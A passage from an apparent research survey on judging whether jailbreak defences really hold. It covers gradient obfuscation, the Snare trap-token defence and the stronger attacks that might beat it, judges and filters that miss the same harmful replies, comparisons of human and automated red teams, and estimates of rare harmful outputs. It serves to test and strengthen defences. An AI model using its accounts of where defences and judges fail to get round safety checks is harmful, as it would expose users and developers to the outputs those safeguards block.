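| The attack fails even with no limit on pixel changes | The search can't force even a harmless phrase with a very long suffix |
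| Random sampling succeeds where the gradient fails | Best-of-N finds jailbreaks that the guided search misses |
| A looser limit on changes brings no more success | A longer suffix or larger budget brings no more success |

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust a failed search, but a search that shows none of them may still be unreliable. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, although it doesn't cover every case.

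### A defence built around the affirmative prefix

*Snare* describes a 2026 defence designed to obstruct suffix searches. The developer picks 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tunes the model so that adding one to a suffix lowers the affirmative-prefix loss and the gradient favours such swaps. The training also keeps the loss on these suffixes above a floor, which should stop them from working. The search should then either get stuck or produce a suffix that the developer can recognise by its trap tokens.

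The paper reports that the average success rate of five suffix attacks on three open models fell from 53% to 1%. But the 1% counts only jailbreaks that the developer can't trace. The attacks still produced 124 jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts, or 8.3%, and the most successful attack, Transfer, worked 30% of the time. Tracing prevents harm only if the developer checks the prompt before releasing the reply. That check would flag about 0.2% of harmless inputs on two of the models and 5% on the third.

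The tracing result also depends heavily on the Transfer attack, which accounts for 91 of the 109 traced jailbreaks. For the other four attacks, the method traced 18 of 33 jailbreaks.

The researchers tested adaptive attackers that avoided the trap tokens or searched for longer, and none succeeded. All of these tests used GCG on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on which ordinary GCG had already failed every time. They also all used the affirmative-prefix loss, sometimes with an added penalty for trap tokens. A stronger test would have started from Transfer, banned the trap tokens, and tried other openings or a judge's score. Increasing the search from 1,000 to 4,000 steps lowered the average loss from 1.19 to 0.95 but produced no successes. The researchers take this as evidence of robustness, but it also resembles the last sign in the table above.

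Another attack, AutoDAN, failed partly because of how it decides when to stop searching. It stops when it gets a reply that isn't a refusal, and the defence trains the model to give harmless replies that aren't refusals. On the defended models, 96% to 100% of the replies it counted as successes were false positives. An attacker with a better judge could have kept searching.

The defence does seem to provide some real protection, because it also reduced the success of attacks that don't optimise a suffix:

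| Attack | Average, undefended | Average, defended | Highest on one defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 38% | 4% | 12% |
| DrAttack, a linguistic method | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| PAIR | 17% | 6% | 10% |

A spoiled gradient can't explain why prompts written by people stopped working. Memorising the training requests doesn't seem to explain the protection either. The main tests reused the 100 training requests, but one attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded on only 0.19% of 520 other requests. Still, the attacks that remain effective succeed much more than 1% of the time, and tracing doesn't work on these three attacks.

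Circuit breakers, too, had looked far stronger against the usual proxy than they did against a better opening and loss.

### Gaps in the prompt space and the judge

Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss a behaviour because it tries the wrong kind of input. A suffix search, for example, doesn't test whether a long conversation would work. A failed attack on an image classifier at least gave some evidence that the classifier was robust to pixel changes within a set limit, but jailbreaks have no such limit. Rando and colleagues note that some attackers can also fine-tune the model's weights, which a search over prompts doesn't cover.

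Rando and colleagues also describe how a defence can miss the same harmful replies as the judge. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful replies, and the judge would flag 90 of them. If the developer installs an output filter that makes the same decisions as the judge, the filter blocks those 90. The judge then reports a success rate of zero, although ten harmful replies still get through. Labelling a sample of the replies that both the filter and the judge passed would help reveal the problem.

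### Human and automated red teams

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences in 2025. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team checked the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the scoring.

An automated search missed weaknesses that people could find. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, it succeeded 69% of the time, while human red-teamers succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken by humans if any of the competition's more than 500 participants broke it, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical tester beats the search.

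In a later comparison, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-Red broke far more test scenarios than human testers did. The two studies used different targets, tasks and ways of counting, so they don't establish whether human or automated red teams are better in general. A developer who wants to rely on a failed search should use both.

Researchers also disagree about whether a program can adapt an attack to a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it can't, because each of their attacks needed careful tuning by hand. *Claudini* argues that AI agents can now do part of this work, and that tests of defences should at least include them. The searches its agents designed for one safeguard model easily beat the published ones. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark of defences for image classifiers, in which the best agents succeeded 21% of the time on real defences and 75% on practice exercises.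 The 2020 claim now looks too strong, and a failed run of an old, unmodified attack is weaker evidence of a model's safety than it used to be.

### Estimating a probability instead of finding a prompt

A developer can also estimate the probability of a harmful output without having to find one. This method, called *low-probability estimation*, requires a precisely defined distribution of inputs, here *p*, and a rule for which outputs count as harmful.

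*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, compares two approaches. The first, importance sampling, draws its inputs from a second distribution *q* and weights the results:

$$P(\text{output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{output occurs on } x]\right]$$

An input that is 1,000 times as common under *q* as under *p* therefore counts as a thousandth of a success. One version adapts GCG to generate these inputs, and its estimate is zero if it never finds one that works.

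The second approach splits each of the model's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the output even if no real sample did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton use an extreme case to explain why estimating an output's probability could work when searching for an input that produces it can't. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because a good hash function behaves like a random one.

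They tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers, using inputs whose tokens were independent. In each test, the event was that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and gave each method roughly 65,536 runs of the model. The table converts the squared errors for the four-layer model into the typical factor by which each method's estimate was off.

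| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 14 times |
| Recombined activations | 9 times |
| Importance sampling, each token position treated separately | 7 times |
| Importance sampling based on GCG | 5 times |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers adjusted every method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* removes this adjustment and finds that the search-based estimates often fall to zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tends to produce overestimates.

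That paper's own method reaches a rare event in stages, each of which keeps the activations closest to producing the token, generates variations of them, and sets a stricter threshold for the next. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the activations would give an estimate of one in a billion. The estimates are less biased than those from recombined activations, but their errors vary more from token to token. A developer most worried about underestimating a danger may prefer the method that errs on the high side. Both studies used tiny models and single tokens, so neither provides a usable safety estimate for a current chatbot.

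The paper also describes 2026 work by Angell and colleagues on a problem closer to red teaming. They estimate how often one fixed prompt leads to a harmful reply by sampling from a modified, less safe version of the model and correcting for the change. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it gives a harmful reply, but the developer still has to choose the prompt.

### Forecasting from a smaller test

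To forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their test, after a transformation. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, the fitted rule is:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 exceeds one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the rule multiplies it by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It forecasts that one prompt in 100,000 will exceed 10<sup>−1.8</sup>, or about 1.7%.

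The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones, that users don't adapt to the model, and that the highest values follow this rule. Jones and colleagues tested it with dangerous chemical and biological requests, mostly using the probability of one specific answer. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was still a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method that fits the whole distribution had an average error of a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

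A smaller experiment sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. Its average error was only a factor of 1.5, but it covered only the substances for which the test set still allowed a forecast. In all the experiments, the forecasts extended to at most a thousand times as many prompts.

Forecasts are useful to a developer who wants to know how often ordinary use will produce a rare failure. They give much less assurance about an attacker, who chooses prompts because they are unusual. Searches are less informative about ordinary use, because they can find a prompt that nobody would ever send by accident.

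### What the developer can say

A failed test of a defence, in Nasr and colleagues' view, shows only that the testers didn't manage to break it. A useful report therefore describes the attempt in enough detail for a reader to judge how hard they tried. For the limerick example, it might read:

> We searched for 20-token suffixes on 200 requests, with 500 steps per request and openings chosen for this model. Neither an independent judge nor two people reading a random sample of replies found a limerick. The same search succeeded on 85% of requests before we added the defence. We did not test conversations, other languages or fine-tuning.

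The comparison with the undefended model shows only that the search can work without the defence. To check whether it still works against the defence, the team can plant a known weakness in a copy of the defended model and see whether the search finds it.

If the 200 requests are a random sample and the judge missed nothing, zero successes give a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the share of similar requests that this search, with this budget, would break. Another attack could break a much larger share. The developer can therefore report that this search found no limericks, but not that the model will not write them.
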